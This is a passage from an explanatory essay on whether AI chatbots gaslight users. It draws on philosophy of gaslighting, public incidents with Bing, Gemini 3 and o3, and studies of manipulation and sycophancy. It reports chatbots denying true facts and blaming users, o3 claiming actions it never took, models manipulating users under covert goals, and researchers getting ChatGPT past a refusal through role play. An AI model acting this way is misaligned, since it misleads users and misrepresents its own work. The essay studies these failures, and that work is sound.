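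- Perspectival subversion means that someone comes to see things from the other person's point of view instead of their own. Maya starts to think of herself as the difficult employee whom her manager has to put up with.

Podosky argues that each of these tends to give other people control over what the person thinks and does. Maya is unlikely to report bullying if she no longer believes that what happened was bullying.

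Researchers who test language models use these terms more loosely. Li and colleagues used the three wrongs to prompt ChatGPT for ways to convince fictional users to think badly of themselves. One user, Penny, knits and is in debt. One plan was to suggest that his hobbies make him seem lazy, and in the resulting conversation the assistant tells him, "You spend all your time knitting instead of being productive." This is unkind and might hurt his self-esteem, but Penny could believe it and still trust his memory, his judgement and his understanding of the word "productive". In another example, a keen traveller has failed a maths test, and the model suggests that travelling may have been a distraction. Li and colleagues call this typical gaslighting, but it is only a guess about the cause of the failure.

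In *CogManip*, "perspectival subversion" means blaming the user's sensitivity, selfishness or lack of professionalism for a problem that lies elsewhere. This is closer to treating Maya's complaint as a symptom than to Podosky's idea. So a model can score highly for "gaslighting" in such tests without giving anyone reason to doubt their own mind.

### Making someone feel unkind

A chatbot could also make Maya feel guilty. She writes, "Please check again, because I don't think that's right," and it replies, "I've spent an hour trying to help you, and you're treating me like a liar." If she drops the matter, it may be because she thinks she has been unfair rather than because she doubts her memory.

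This is what Manne calls moral gaslighting, as with the woman whose partner had started drinking again. It can target any belief, feeling or other state of mind that a person is entitled to. Manne thinks it may be easier than convincing someone that they are insane. Most people are confident that they are sane, but being a good person is a harder standard to meet, and conscientious people often worry that they are too suspicious or unforgiving.

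Praise can have the same effect as blame. Manne describes Debra Newell, who found arrest warrants and prison records showing that her husband, John Meehan, was a con man. Meehan told her that he had been set up, that she was a forgiving person and that she was the love of his life. He never called her crazy. Newell also felt guilty about breaking her commitment to the marriage, and she took him back despite the documents.

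Manne does not count denial or disagreement alone as gaslighting. There must also be a criticism that hurts, so calling someone slightly over-cautious would not be enough. Few employees would care if an HR chatbot called them unfair, but someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night might care a great deal.

Manne's definition is broader than the working definition in that it covers feelings as well as beliefs. If a chatbot makes Maya ashamed of being angry about the flights, Manne could call that gaslighting even if Maya never doubts her memory or judgement. Under the working definition, it would be gaslighting only if the chatbot gave Maya reason to distrust her judgement that the anger is fair.

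### What a chat changes

The biggest difference between Maya's position and Paula's is that Maya may have a transcript. One of Manne's cases shows how much a record can matter. An actor called Rob remembered breaking his arm as a child. His mother said she was a nurse and would have remembered, and his sister, the self-appointed keeper of the family's memories, didn't recall it either. His father produced photographs from later that summer in which Rob had no cast. Hospital records eventually proved Rob right. His relatives had forgotten, so his case is a clearer example of unintentional gaslighting than that of the partner who hid his drinking.

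The photographs were genuine too, but they seemed to contradict a true memory because they showed the wrong part of the summer. A chat transcript can mislead in the same way if it leaves out an earlier conversation. Records are still useful enough that the National Domestic Violence Hotline's *A Deeper Look Into Gaslighting* advises people who leave an abusive partner in a hurry to take their documented proof with them. The claim that a transcript protects a chatbot's users is an inference from cases like these, and Newell's return to her husband shows that documents do not always settle the matter.

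Control of the record also matters. McDonald discusses a scene in George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, where a commandment on the barn wall forbids animals to sleep in a bed. The ruling pigs start sleeping in beds and secretly add the words "with sheets" to the commandment. Their spokesman, Squealer, maintains that the rule always said this, and argues that a pile of straw is a bed too. He can mislead the animals about what "bed" means without controlling the wall, but he needs that control to mislead them about the rule's wording.

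Maya's employer may hold the only full copy of her conversation. If the chatbot can also edit calendars or files, it could change what they are arguing about, much as Gregory moves the brooch. None of these studies observed either possibility.

Voice conversations may leave users less to check. Husk could show that ChatGPT had miscounted the letters in "seventeen" because he had recorded the conversation. Without a recording or saved transcript, a user has only their memory, which a denial calls into question. A written transcript also omits the speaker's tone, which is often the best evidence of whether they were joking. This too is inference, since *CogManip* tested only text and leaves voice to future work.

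A chatbot's fluency may give it authority. Manne argues that when a powerful person repeats a lie confidently enough, listeners can feel incompetent or insolent for questioning it. A chatbot that writes equally polished sentences whether it is right or wrong might have a similar effect. But Manne is writing about power between people, and Husk was not impressed by the fluency. Neither Li and colleagues nor Yue and colleagues tested the effect of fluency separately.

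A model can also use personal details to tailor its reframing and criticism when told to. Li and colleagues gave ChatGPT short profiles of fictional users, and it used details such as Penny's knitting and debts in its attacks. But ChatGPT wrote both sides of these conversations, and its instructions told the simulated user to cooperate. The study therefore does not show that a chatbot would use a real person's stored details this way unprompted, or that the person would believe it. If a chatbot did use them, true details could make a false conclusion more convincing. Maya really has been sleeping badly, so "this is exhaustion talking" sounds as if it comes from someone who knows her.

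A chatbot's constant availability could make gaslighting easier or harder. It can repeat a denial at three in the morning, when Maya's friends are asleep. Stark argues that gaslighters need leverage, meaning that the other person must care what they think. Months of daily use might create that leverage, but none of these studies measured this. Maya can also close the chat, or paste the message into another chatbot and ask what it means. Within seconds, she can get the kind of second opinion that Gregory had to keep visitors away to stop Paula from getting, although another chatbot built on the same model may make the same mistake.

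## Why models insist on errors and blame the user

A chatbot could give most of the replies Maya received without anyone telling it to. It would do so if it got something wrong, stuck to the mistake when the user objected, and blamed the objection on a fault in the user. Several technical causes can contribute to this behaviour, sometimes in the same conversation.

### Training data that stop at a date

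Developers train a language model on text collected up to a certain date, usually months before they release it, and people may then use it for a year or more. The model gets information about later events only if it can search the web or someone mentions them in the conversation. Otherwise, it answers from text written before those events happened.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. The model insisted that it was still 2024, the year its main training data ended, according to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and described the "dead giveaways" it claimed to see in them. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. With search on,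 the model confirmed the headlines and replied, "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong." It also apologised for "gaslighting" him.

Gemini 3 used the word "gaslighting" loosely in that apology. It had accused Karpathy of lying, which gives an honest person no new reason to doubt their own memory. He could also have checked the date on any calendar.

The model had some reason to question the images. Without the search tool, everything it saw came from Karpathy, and people do forge news pages. But even before he showed it anything, it had good reason to expect a later date. People mostly use a model after its training data end, so a model whose data end in 2024 is probably running in 2025 or later.

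Users have reported other versions of this mistake. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on a Google forum, the model's reasoning described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and blamed the clock on the user's machine. When the user questioned this, it apologised for "a complete error", then wrote that April 2025 was "only about a year from now". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how Gemini 3, while editing a newsletter about recent events, treated the text as "a purely fictional scenario". A commenter on another post, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, wondered whether this is a side effect of training models to resist prompt injection, in which attackers plant misleading instructions in the text a model reads. That is a guess, but a model trained to distrust strange claims might well reject some true ones.

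*ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* is a writer's account of a similar dispute in 2026. ChatGPT said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York City, although he had taken office on 1 January. It told the writer, "You cannot publish this as written." This was a stubborn factual error rather than gaslighting. The writer could have checked the fact in any newspaper, and in the quoted reply ChatGPT disputes the writer's facts without questioning their memory or judgement.

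### Messages the model cannot see

When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software around the model may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The model may get no sign that anything is missing. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in her tenth message, and by her three-hundredth the model can see only the last 200. If she writes, "As I told you, I can't eat nuts," the model could accurately reply, "I can't see that message." If it replies, "You didn't mention an allergy," the claim is false, but she may believe it because she expects software to keep better records than she does.

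Something similar can happen between conversations, as it did with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In the blog post *Bing*, Willison (2023) collected some of its strangest exchanges, including one in which it insisted that the year was 2022. When someone then gave the chatbot a link to the post, it replied that Willison had made up the conversation and that it contained "things that I would never say". The chatbot could not see its conversations with other users, so it had no basis for denying what it had said in them and could have replied that it did not know.

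### Invented accounts of its own actions

A model often has no record of how it produced an answer, so when a user asks what it did, it writes a plausible account that may be false. It can also misdescribe its abilities, though it does not always blame the user when the error is pointed out. In another exchange that Willison reproduces, Bing's chatbot told a user that it stored all its conversations and could recall the previous one, but it produced only an empty box. When the user said there was nothing there, the chatbot replied, "I think there is a problem with my memory."

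Other models have been harder to correct. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, claimed to have taken actions it had not taken and defended those claims when challenged. ChatGPT also falsely claimed to have escalated Allan Brooks's complaint. Users usually cannot see whether a model has done what it says, but they can sometimes check the result. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool followed the links the model gave as references, and every one led to a missing page.

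### Carrying on a quarrel

Bing's dispute about the date began on 12 February 2023, when a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot said the film would come out on 16 December 2022, "which is in the future", and in the next sentence gave the current date as 12 February 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. When the user pointed out the contradiction, the chatbot wrongly said that the year was 2022 and apologised for saying 2023.

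An early training cut-off cannot fully explain this, because the chatbot had already given the right date. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* also notes that the chatbot gave this date when asked directly. The chatbot may have drawn on text from before the film's release, which would describe the film as forthcoming. It then kept its replies consistent with the claim that the film was not out yet, even though this meant changing the year it gave.

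The chatbot suggested that the user check the date on a device. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, it replied that the phone might have the wrong settings or a virus. It had already said that the user might be "confused or mistaken", and it later called them "unreasonable and stubborn". Finally, it told the user to apologise, let it help with something else, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude", and it supplied buttons for the first two options. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the user came to doubt the year.

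The security researcher Marcus Hutchins also got a similar argument by asking about another film, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The chatbot told him, "I'm not gaslighting you, I'm telling you the truth."

Next-word prediction helps explain why the tone got worse. Angry remarks in an argument usually lead to more angry remarks, so a model continuing an argument is likely to produce another, which then becomes part of the text it continues. When Curious_Evolver wrote "trust me on this one", the chatbot repeated the phrase in its next reply. Next-word prediction can also lead to blame. If the model keeps repeating its claim, the most plausible remaining explanations for the disagreement are that the user is confused, the phone is broken or the evidence is fake.

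The psychotherapist Martha Crawford, who reviewed some of Bing's conversations for the *Futurism* writer Al-Sibai, said, "This is a mirror." In the date dispute, though, the user was blunt but never insulting, so the chatbot was not simply mirroring the user. It may have reproduced quarrels from its training data. When Li and colleagues gave Llama 2 a conversation that already contained gaslighting, the model continued in the same style, which is better evidence that earlier messages affect tone.

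Willison had two other theories. Bing's leaked instructions told it to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and he suspected that Microsoft had relied on such instructions instead of training the model on human feedback. He also thought the instructions might have dropped out of the context window in long conversations. Within days, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation. The limit made sense whether hostility built up over a conversation or the instructions got lost, so it does not show which explanation was right.

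### Rewards for sounding sure

After the first stage of training, developers usually refine a chatbot using people's judgements about which answers are better. This can reward confidence if people cannot tell which answer is right. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such training can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

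Automatic scoring can also encourage guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. The model then gains by answering only if:

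*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, and if a wrong answer loses three points, the threshold is 75 per cent.

OpenAI's results for o3 are consistent with the model attempting to answer more often than an earlier model, o1. On PersonQA, one of OpenAI's internal tests, o3's accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for o1 (quoted in Willison, 2025). But its rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, was 33 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for o1. OpenAI said that o3 tended to make more claims overall, both right and wrong, and that the company needed more research to understand why. The scores therefore do not show that o3's training rewarded confidence.

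They also give little evidence of how o3 responds when a user disagrees. Shah and colleagues note that systems trained to predict people's judgements can favour answers that agree with the user, so training on those judgements might make a model back down. The same training could therefore produce a model that states its first answer confidently and then abandons it too easily.

### Error or abuse

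In *Can AI Gaslight You?*, the psychoanalyst Robin Stern (2023) discusses a different conversation with Bing's chatbot. In a two-hour chat, it told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that he was unhappily married and really in love with it. Stern sees concrete examples of gaslighting behaviour in this, but no abusive gaslighting relationship. She points out that the conversation had a definite start and finish.

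The chatbot claimed to know Roose's feelings better than he did, much as Maya's chatbot claimed to know her real motives. Stern says that Roose had trouble sleeping that night, but she does not say that he came to doubt his marriage. Her definition of gaslighting also requires a need to control and a power dynamic, and the chatbot seems to have had little power over a journalist who could close the chat window.

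In the dispute about the date, Bing's chatbot may simply have been confused rather than abusive, and the AI Incident Database classes the intent behind its entry on the chatbot as "Unintentional". This is a good reason not to accuse the chatbot of malice, but getting the year wrong does not explain everything it wrote. It also told the user, "You have been wrong, confused, and rude", and nothing about the date or the film supports that claim about the user.

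Some accounts of gaslighting require no harmful aim, so on those accounts an error could still be gaslighting. Adults rarely get the year wrong, and doctors ask patients what year it is when they check for confusion. Insisting that the user had the year wrong was therefore a strong challenge by Kirk-Giannini's standard. As with the "seventeen" video, the exchange falls short of gaslighting because the user did not trust the chatbot, but the same replies could gaslight someone who did.

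### Models that give way too easily

Developers might try to prevent such disputes by training models to accept corrections. But users can be wrong too, and several studies have tested how models respond when users reject a correct answer. These studies use "gaslighting" to describe what users do to models.

OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up about 35 to 42 per cent of their correct answers after a false objection, as calculated from the falls in accuracy that Zhu and colleagues measured. On one problem, all three correctly gave a circle's radius as 5. After the objection they changed it to 4 and invented reasoning to support the new answer.

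Zhu and colleagues chose a harder set of 1,025 questions, deliberately favouring those on which these same models had already given in. Accuracy fell by more than 53 points on this set, but because of how the questions were chosen, the drop is a poor guide to ordinary use.

In *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 1,013 questions about videos. When a model answered correctly, they flatly denied the answer, posed as an authority, or expressed frustration or disappointment. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 54.8 per cent of its correct answers, and Qwen3-VL, a large open model, abandoned 71.9 per cent. The researchers then changed the system prompt to make the models rely on what the video showed. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 8.67 per cent, but Qwen3-VL's fell only to 64 per cent. Three smaller models improved by one to nine percentage points.

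Like the models in the earlier study, these models often invented evidence for their new answers. Qwen3-VL first answered correctly that an athlete was indoors, but after a denial it described "a bright, clear blue sky" in the background. A neutral "Are you sure?" consistently did less damage than an emotional denial.

Shah and colleagues asked whether models that process images more like the human brain are harder to mislead. They measured how well the image-processing parts of 12 models predicted activity in several areas of the visual cortex, then tested the models with 76,800 misleading prompts. Models that better matched the early visual cortex, which handles basic features such as edges, were misled less often (a correlation of −0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.74 to −0.03).

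If this holds up, a model that processes images more faithfully may be harder to talk out of what they show. The evidence is weak, though. The study covered only twelve models, and the correlation for the visual cortex as a whole was not statistically significant. Only one of the 30 comparisons between six brain areas and five types of misleading prompt was significant, and chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

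### Why models need to respond to evidence

The Zhu and Tang studies measured only how often models abandoned correct answers. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score for robustness in either study, but it would also reject every true correction, as Bing's chatbot did. Gemini 3 Pro scored better with the new system prompt in the Tang study, but the study did not test whether the prompt also made the model reject users who were right.

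The same model can reject true corrections and accept false ones. Karpathy could not convince Gemini 3 of the date with genuine evidence, yet Tang and colleagues got the Pro version to abandon more than half of its correct answers by falsely telling it they were wrong. Making a model generally firmer or more compliant would therefore reduce one mistake but could worsen the other.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Careful users object to 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Misinformed users object to 10 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones. Assume that anyone who objects to a wrong answer supplies the correct one. The table uses these invented figures to show how many answers are right under each approach after the model responds to the objections.

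| How the model responds | With careful users | With misinformed users |
|---|---|---|
| It never changes its answer | 80 | 80 |
| It always accepts the user's correction | 87 | 50 |
| It checks the evidence and settles 9 in 10 disputes correctly | 93 | 85 |

With careful users, the model that never changes its answer insists on 15 errors that they have correctly pointed out, and each could turn into an argument like Bing's. The model that always changes its answer when challenged avoids such arguments, but it confirms 40 mistakes made by misinformed users. Checking the evidence works better with both groups, and the model can do it without first identifying the kind of user.

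Training a model to admit fault can also make it admit faults it does not have. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* summarises the results for a version of GPT-5 on five hallucination tests. The model hallucinated and admitted it 39.2 per cent of the time, but 11 per cent of the time it confessed to a hallucination that had not happened, so more than a fifth of its confessions were false. This is only indirect evidence of what would happen if developers trained a model to give way to users, because the model was not replying to a user's objection.

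A model with access to evidence may still use it badly. Gemini 3 accepted the date once it could search the web, but Bing's chatbot could search throughout its dispute and still insisted that the year was 2022. When a model cannot check, it can at least state what its answer is based on. Gemini 3 could have told Karpathy that its training data ended in 2024 and that it could not check the current date.

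## How often models gaslight in tests

Bing's chatbot, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT's voice mode all insisted that their errors were correct in conversations that users later made public. People share their strangest conversations, so these cases give little idea of how often this happens. Four research teams have instead generated large numbers of conversations and counted the cases of gaslighting. Their results range from no flat denials in 13,000 conversations to gaslighting in 92 per cent of a much smaller set. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers told the models to do and how they defined gaslighting. None of the teams measured how often chatbots gaslight people in ordinary use.

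### Models trained to gaslight

Li and colleagues ran the earliest of the four studies in 2024, on three small open models from 2023: Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. They first had ChatGPT write 2,000 conversations in which an assistant, usually playing a psychologist, gaslights a user who is already in a bad mood. ChatGPT refused when asked directly, so the team framed the task as role play. ChatGPT then replaced the assistant's replies in each conversation with kind ones.

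The team used 1,752 of the gaslighting conversations to retrain the open models in two ways. The simpler method trained a model to imitate the gaslighting replies. The other added a second stage that trained the model to prefer those replies to alternatives. The team then tried to get the models to gaslight and scored their replies on eight aspects of harm. On average, the retrained models resisted 29.26 per cent less well than the originals.

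This misuse is realistic because anyone can download an open model and retrain it, and 1,752 short conversations is very little text. Ordinary safety checks might not detect the change, since the retrained models were about as harmful as the originals on a standard set of dangerous questions. Software that looks for abusive language can also miss gaslighting, which doesn't require insults or slurs.

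Li and colleagues also tried to train gaslighting out of the models. One method used only the conversations in which the assistant was kind. A second gave the model a conversation in which the assistant had been gaslighting the user, and trained it to write a kind reply next. A third added a stage that rewarded kind replies over gaslighting ones. The second method made models 12.05 per cent more resistant on average, and lowered their scores for general helpfulness by about 2 per cent. Training models to recover from a bad conversation makes sense, because they readily continue in whatever style a conversation has taken.

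A model that already behaves fairly well has more room to get worse than to improve, so we can't conclude from the two percentages that gaslighting is easier to teach than to remove.

The bigger problem is that a true but unwelcome reply can count as gaslighting, because the researchers describe the harm as self-deprecation and depression as well as self-doubt. In their sample conversation with Penny, a knitter who is in debt, the gaslighting assistant asks whether his debt might be connected with the way he handles money, as a debt adviser would. In the safe version, the assistant says that money trouble is common and adds, "Your dedication to knitting is impressive." If Penny is in debt because he spends too much on knitting, the first reply helps him more.

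The first training method makes this worse. It trains the assistant to always give detailed encouragement and comfort, however negative the user's mood. A model that learned this thoroughly would never call Penny lazy, but it might also never tell him to make a budget. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks constant encouragement for most of a month. Training against gaslighting would need examples in which the assistant delivers bad news without undermining the user's confidence in their own mind.

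### Models told to manipulate, or only to persuade

A company can make a chatbot manipulative without retraining it if a system prompt is enough. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) tested what three larger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, would write when instructed. Each model wrote conversations in which a chatbot steers someone towards a particular choice, such as paying for the premium version of an app or voting a certain way in a referendum. Some instructions named one of seven manipulative tactics, including gaslighting, while others asked the chatbot only to be persuasive or only to be helpful. Seven people then rated 553 of the conversations.

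The raters saw manipulation in about 84 per cent of the conversations where the instructions called for it, and in 10 per cent of the helpful ones. They recognised gaslighting in 92 per cent of the conversations where the instructions named it, a higher rate than for any other tactic. Even when the chatbots were only meant to persuade, raters found 75 per cent of the conversations manipulative and saw gaslighting in 56 per cent, about twice the rate for guilt-tripping or stirring up fear.

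However, a single model wrote both sides of each conversation. When asked to write a scene with a persuasive chatbot, a model may draw heavily on descriptions of pushy salesmen in its training data. It also makes the imaginary user waver whenever that suits the scene.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third read cards that favoured one side of a question about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The others discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The researchers always gave the model a covert goal, such as getting the person to oppose the policy. For one group, they used the system prompt to instruct the model to pursue this goal with specific manipulative cues. For the other, the system prompt included the goal but no mention of cues, and they instructed the model not to deceive the person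 or invent misinformation.

The researchers counted eight kinds of cue, but only in the conversations about public policy. When they told the model to use these cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the goal.

These figures look much lower than those from *ChatbotManip*, but one study counted replies and the other counted whole conversations. If a proportion *p* of replies contain a cue, and cues occur independently, the chance of at least one in a conversation with five replies is:

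1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a cue, Gemini 3 Pro | Estimated conversations with a cue | Conversations rated manipulative in *ChatbotManip* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use manipulation | 30.3% | 84% | 84% |
| Pursue a goal or persuade, with no mention of manipulation | 8.8% | 37% | 75% |

The studies roughly agree about models instructed to manipulate. The exact match is luck, since cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both estimates. Counting alone can't explain the gap in the second row. Gemini 3 Pro is a newer model, was instructed not to deceive, and was talking to people who could disagree with it. The two teams also used different lists of tactics, and Akbulut and colleagues used a model judge to label replies, which was much less accurate on borderline replies than on clear ones.

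Using simulated users probably affects the rates as well. When Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with a language model playing the participant, the rates more than doubled, to 64.5 per cent with instructions to manipulate and 22.3 per cent with the goal alone. They think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently. But they were also freer to prompt the model aggressively when no real person would read the replies, which could explain some of the increase.

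A third version, run with simulated users, gave the model no covert goal and asked it only to help the participant decide. Cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of replies. Together with the 10 per cent for helpful chatbots in *ChatbotManip*, this suggests that a model manipulates mainly when someone has given it a side to take. A person asking for advice usually cannot tell whether someone has done so.

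### What the raters counted

Contro and colleagues used Noggle's definition of gaslighting, which is making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's advice. This definition includes cases where the doubt is warranted. That could explain much of the 56 per cent, because anyone who argues successfully against an opinion gives its holder some reason to doubt the judgement behind it.

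Suppose a manager tells a chatbot that her team gets by with the free version of a meeting app. The chatbot could reply, "Your last four meetings each ran 20 minutes over," or, "Managers who say that usually can't see how badly their meetings go." Either reply might make her doubt her judgement and buy the upgrade, so a rater could fairly mark both as gaslighting under Noggle's definition. Only the second qualifies under the working definition, because that reply gives her no evidence about her meetings.

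One of the study's sample conversations is close to this. A chatbot selling a premium meeting tool implies that without it the user is "not quite hitting your stride as a leader". GPT-4o wrote this as an example of "negging", which means making someone feel bad about themselves and suggesting that they will feel better if they comply. But the remark also attacks the user's view of her own competence without evidence. This overlap probably explains why raters often saw negging in the conversations that were supposed to show gaslighting.

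The raters also disagreed with one another. Three people rated each of 100 conversations, and their agreement on gaslighting was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On a second measure, designed for cases where most items fall into one class, it was 0.24, the lowest for any of the seven tactics. Agreement on whether a conversation was manipulative at all was higher, at 0.61 and 0.80 on the same measures. The 75 per cent figure for manipulation is therefore more reliable than the 56 per cent figure for gaslighting, which might have been quite different with other raters.

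Some researchers count even milder remarks as gaslighting. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of how manipulative chatbots change people's beliefs, illustrates gaslighting with the question "Are you sure that's really what you want?" A considerate shop assistant might ask that before cutting expensive cloth. It could be part of gaslighting if a chatbot asked it every time an anxious user made her own choice, but the question by itself gives her no reason to think her judgement is poor.

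The cue closest to gaslighting in the Gemini study is "doubt in user's perception", which is a broader category. It was less frequent than the top three cues, which were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and "othering" (blaming or disparaging a group of outsiders), so it made up at most a quarter of all the cues. Gaslighting in the strict sense can only be part of that.

The number may have been lower because participants discussed topics such as farm subsidies in India and facial recognition by the American police. Disputing what someone remembers would do little to help a model win an argument about farm subsidies, but it could obviously help a chatbot arguing with Maya about her cancelled holiday.

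### Why no model flatly denied a fact

*CogManip*, a 2026 test by Yue and colleagues, separates flat denial from subtler tactics. It covered 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 invented scenarios split equally among emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic issues, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o played a user with a set personality and some psychological weak spots, while the model under test had an objective hidden from the user. After four turns, GPT-4o also scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies.

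The judge found two of the strategies, fact denial and doubling down, in none of the 13,000 conversations. Doubling down ordinarily means defending a claim more firmly after someone has challenged it. Obfuscation (confusing the issue) and perspectival subversion (in this test, blaming the user's sensitivity or selfishness) each averaged between 2 and 3.

An average score of 2.5 for perspectival subversion could mean either that every conversation contained a little of it or that a quarter of them scored 10 and the rest scored 0. The judge also read the private reasoning that each model had to write before replying, so a model could score points for a plan that the user never saw and that the model may not have carried out.

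Yue and colleagues think flat denials are absent because safety training penalises openly hostile replies, which pushes models towards methods that are harder to spot. This may be partly right, but safety training has not removed flat denials altogether. Gemini 3 had been through it when it accused Karpathy of showing it fakes, and ChatGPT's voice mode still told Husk five times that "seventeen" has three e's.

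Another possible explanation is that each scenario begins with a user asking for advice about a dilemma. A model can double down only after it has said something wrong and the user has noticed. It can deny a fact only if the user asserts one that it has some reason to contradict. None of the five groups of scenarios is about a model's own mistake, whereas the disputes with Bing's chatbot, Gemini 3 and the voice mode all began with one.

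A count of zero is much weaker evidence if the model had few opportunities to deny a fact. When something fails to happen in *n* independent chances, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. If all 13,000 conversations gave the model a chance to deny a fact, the rate is probably below about 0.02 per cent. If only 100 of them did, it could be as high as 3 per cent. Nobody has reported how many did. Models might therefore deny facts very rarely when they give advice but quite often when a user catches them in an error, which would be consistent with both *CogManip* and the public cases.

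To find out, researchers could plant the mistake themselves. They could start each conversation with a message in which the model approves Maya's leave, then have her quote it after the approval has disappeared from the system. The judge would count how often the model admits the contradiction, says it cannot tell, denies the message or blames her memory. Maya should be wrong in half the conversations, so that a model could not score well just by giving in. The sycophancy tests by Zhu's and Tang's teams already cover a version of that half, since their simulated users always reject a correct answer.

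The table shows how little the four studies have in common.

| Study | Who played the user | What the model had to do | Nearest thing to gaslighting that the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ChatGPT | Continue conversations designed to draw out gaslighting | Replies harmful to the user's state of mind | Resistance fell by 29% after training on gaslighting |
| Contro and colleagues | The model that wrote the chatbot's lines | Gaslight, or only persuade | Making the user doubt their judgement and rely on the chatbot | 92% of conversations, or 56% |
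| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | Pursue a hidden objective | Fact denial; perspectival subversion | None; an average of 2 to 3 out of 10 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Real people | Pursue a covert goal, with or without orders to manipulate | Questioning the user's perspective, capabilities or memory | At most a quarter of the cues in policy conversations |

### Why more manipulation did not reliably work better

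The Gemini study is the only one of the four that can link a model's tactics to changes in real people's opinions. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Among those who started on the opposite side of a policy from the model, about 49 per cent switched sides when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 46 per cent when it was given only the goal. Of those who read the cards, 31 per cent switched. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but the difference between 49 and 46 per cent was not statistically significant.

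One likely reason is that ordinary argument accounted for most of the effect. Even when the model was told to manipulate, about 70 per cent of its replies contained no manipulative cue. A model can also answer each objection as it comes up, which gives it an advantage over a set of cards.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the news and other people. Akbulut and colleagues describe no such link for casting doubt on the user's own perception. These are correlations, and the causation may run the other way. For example, a model might turn to guilt because the participant is refusing to budge. No cue was significantly linked to whether people went on to sign a petition or give up part of their payment for the cause.

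Orders to manipulate made a difference on other topics. In the conversations about supplements, 55 per cent of those who disagreed with the model came to agree with it when it had such orders, compared with 41 per cent when it had only the goal. The cards persuaded 46 per cent. In the conversations about investments, the orders made people significantly more likely to put more money into the fund they already preferred (49 per cent, against 42 per cent with the goal alone). The researchers did not count cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the extra persuasion came from manipulation or from something else the instructions changed.

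*CogManip* appears to contradict this. Its judge scored each simulated user's independence, and the scores were lower when the model was more manipulative (a correlation of −0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model in each group of scenarios). The correlation was −0.47 for perspectival subversion alone and close to zero for obfuscation. But GPT-4o, which played the users, may give in to pressure more predictably than people do. The judge may also rate a model as more manipulative when it sees the user give in, which would strengthen the correlation. Where the two studies conflict, the one with real participants is better evidence of how people respond.

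Neither study measured the effect that defines gaslighting, a loss of trust in one's own judgement. A participant who changes her mind about farm subsidies may trust her judgement as much as before. The Gemini study's closing questions covered topics such as participants' attitudes to AI, their confidence in using it and their impressions of the chatbot, but not whether they now had less faith in their own memory or reasoning.

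### Refusals, real products and newer models

Misuse by instruction works only if the model complies, and models differ in how readily they do. Kowal, Timm and colleagues, in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade users on extreme subjects such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request, without any tricks to get round its safeguards. But a model's refusal to promote extremism may offer little protection against gaslighting. An instruction to tell customers that they have misremembered a refund looks like routine business, so a model could follow it without recognising anything it has learned to refuse.

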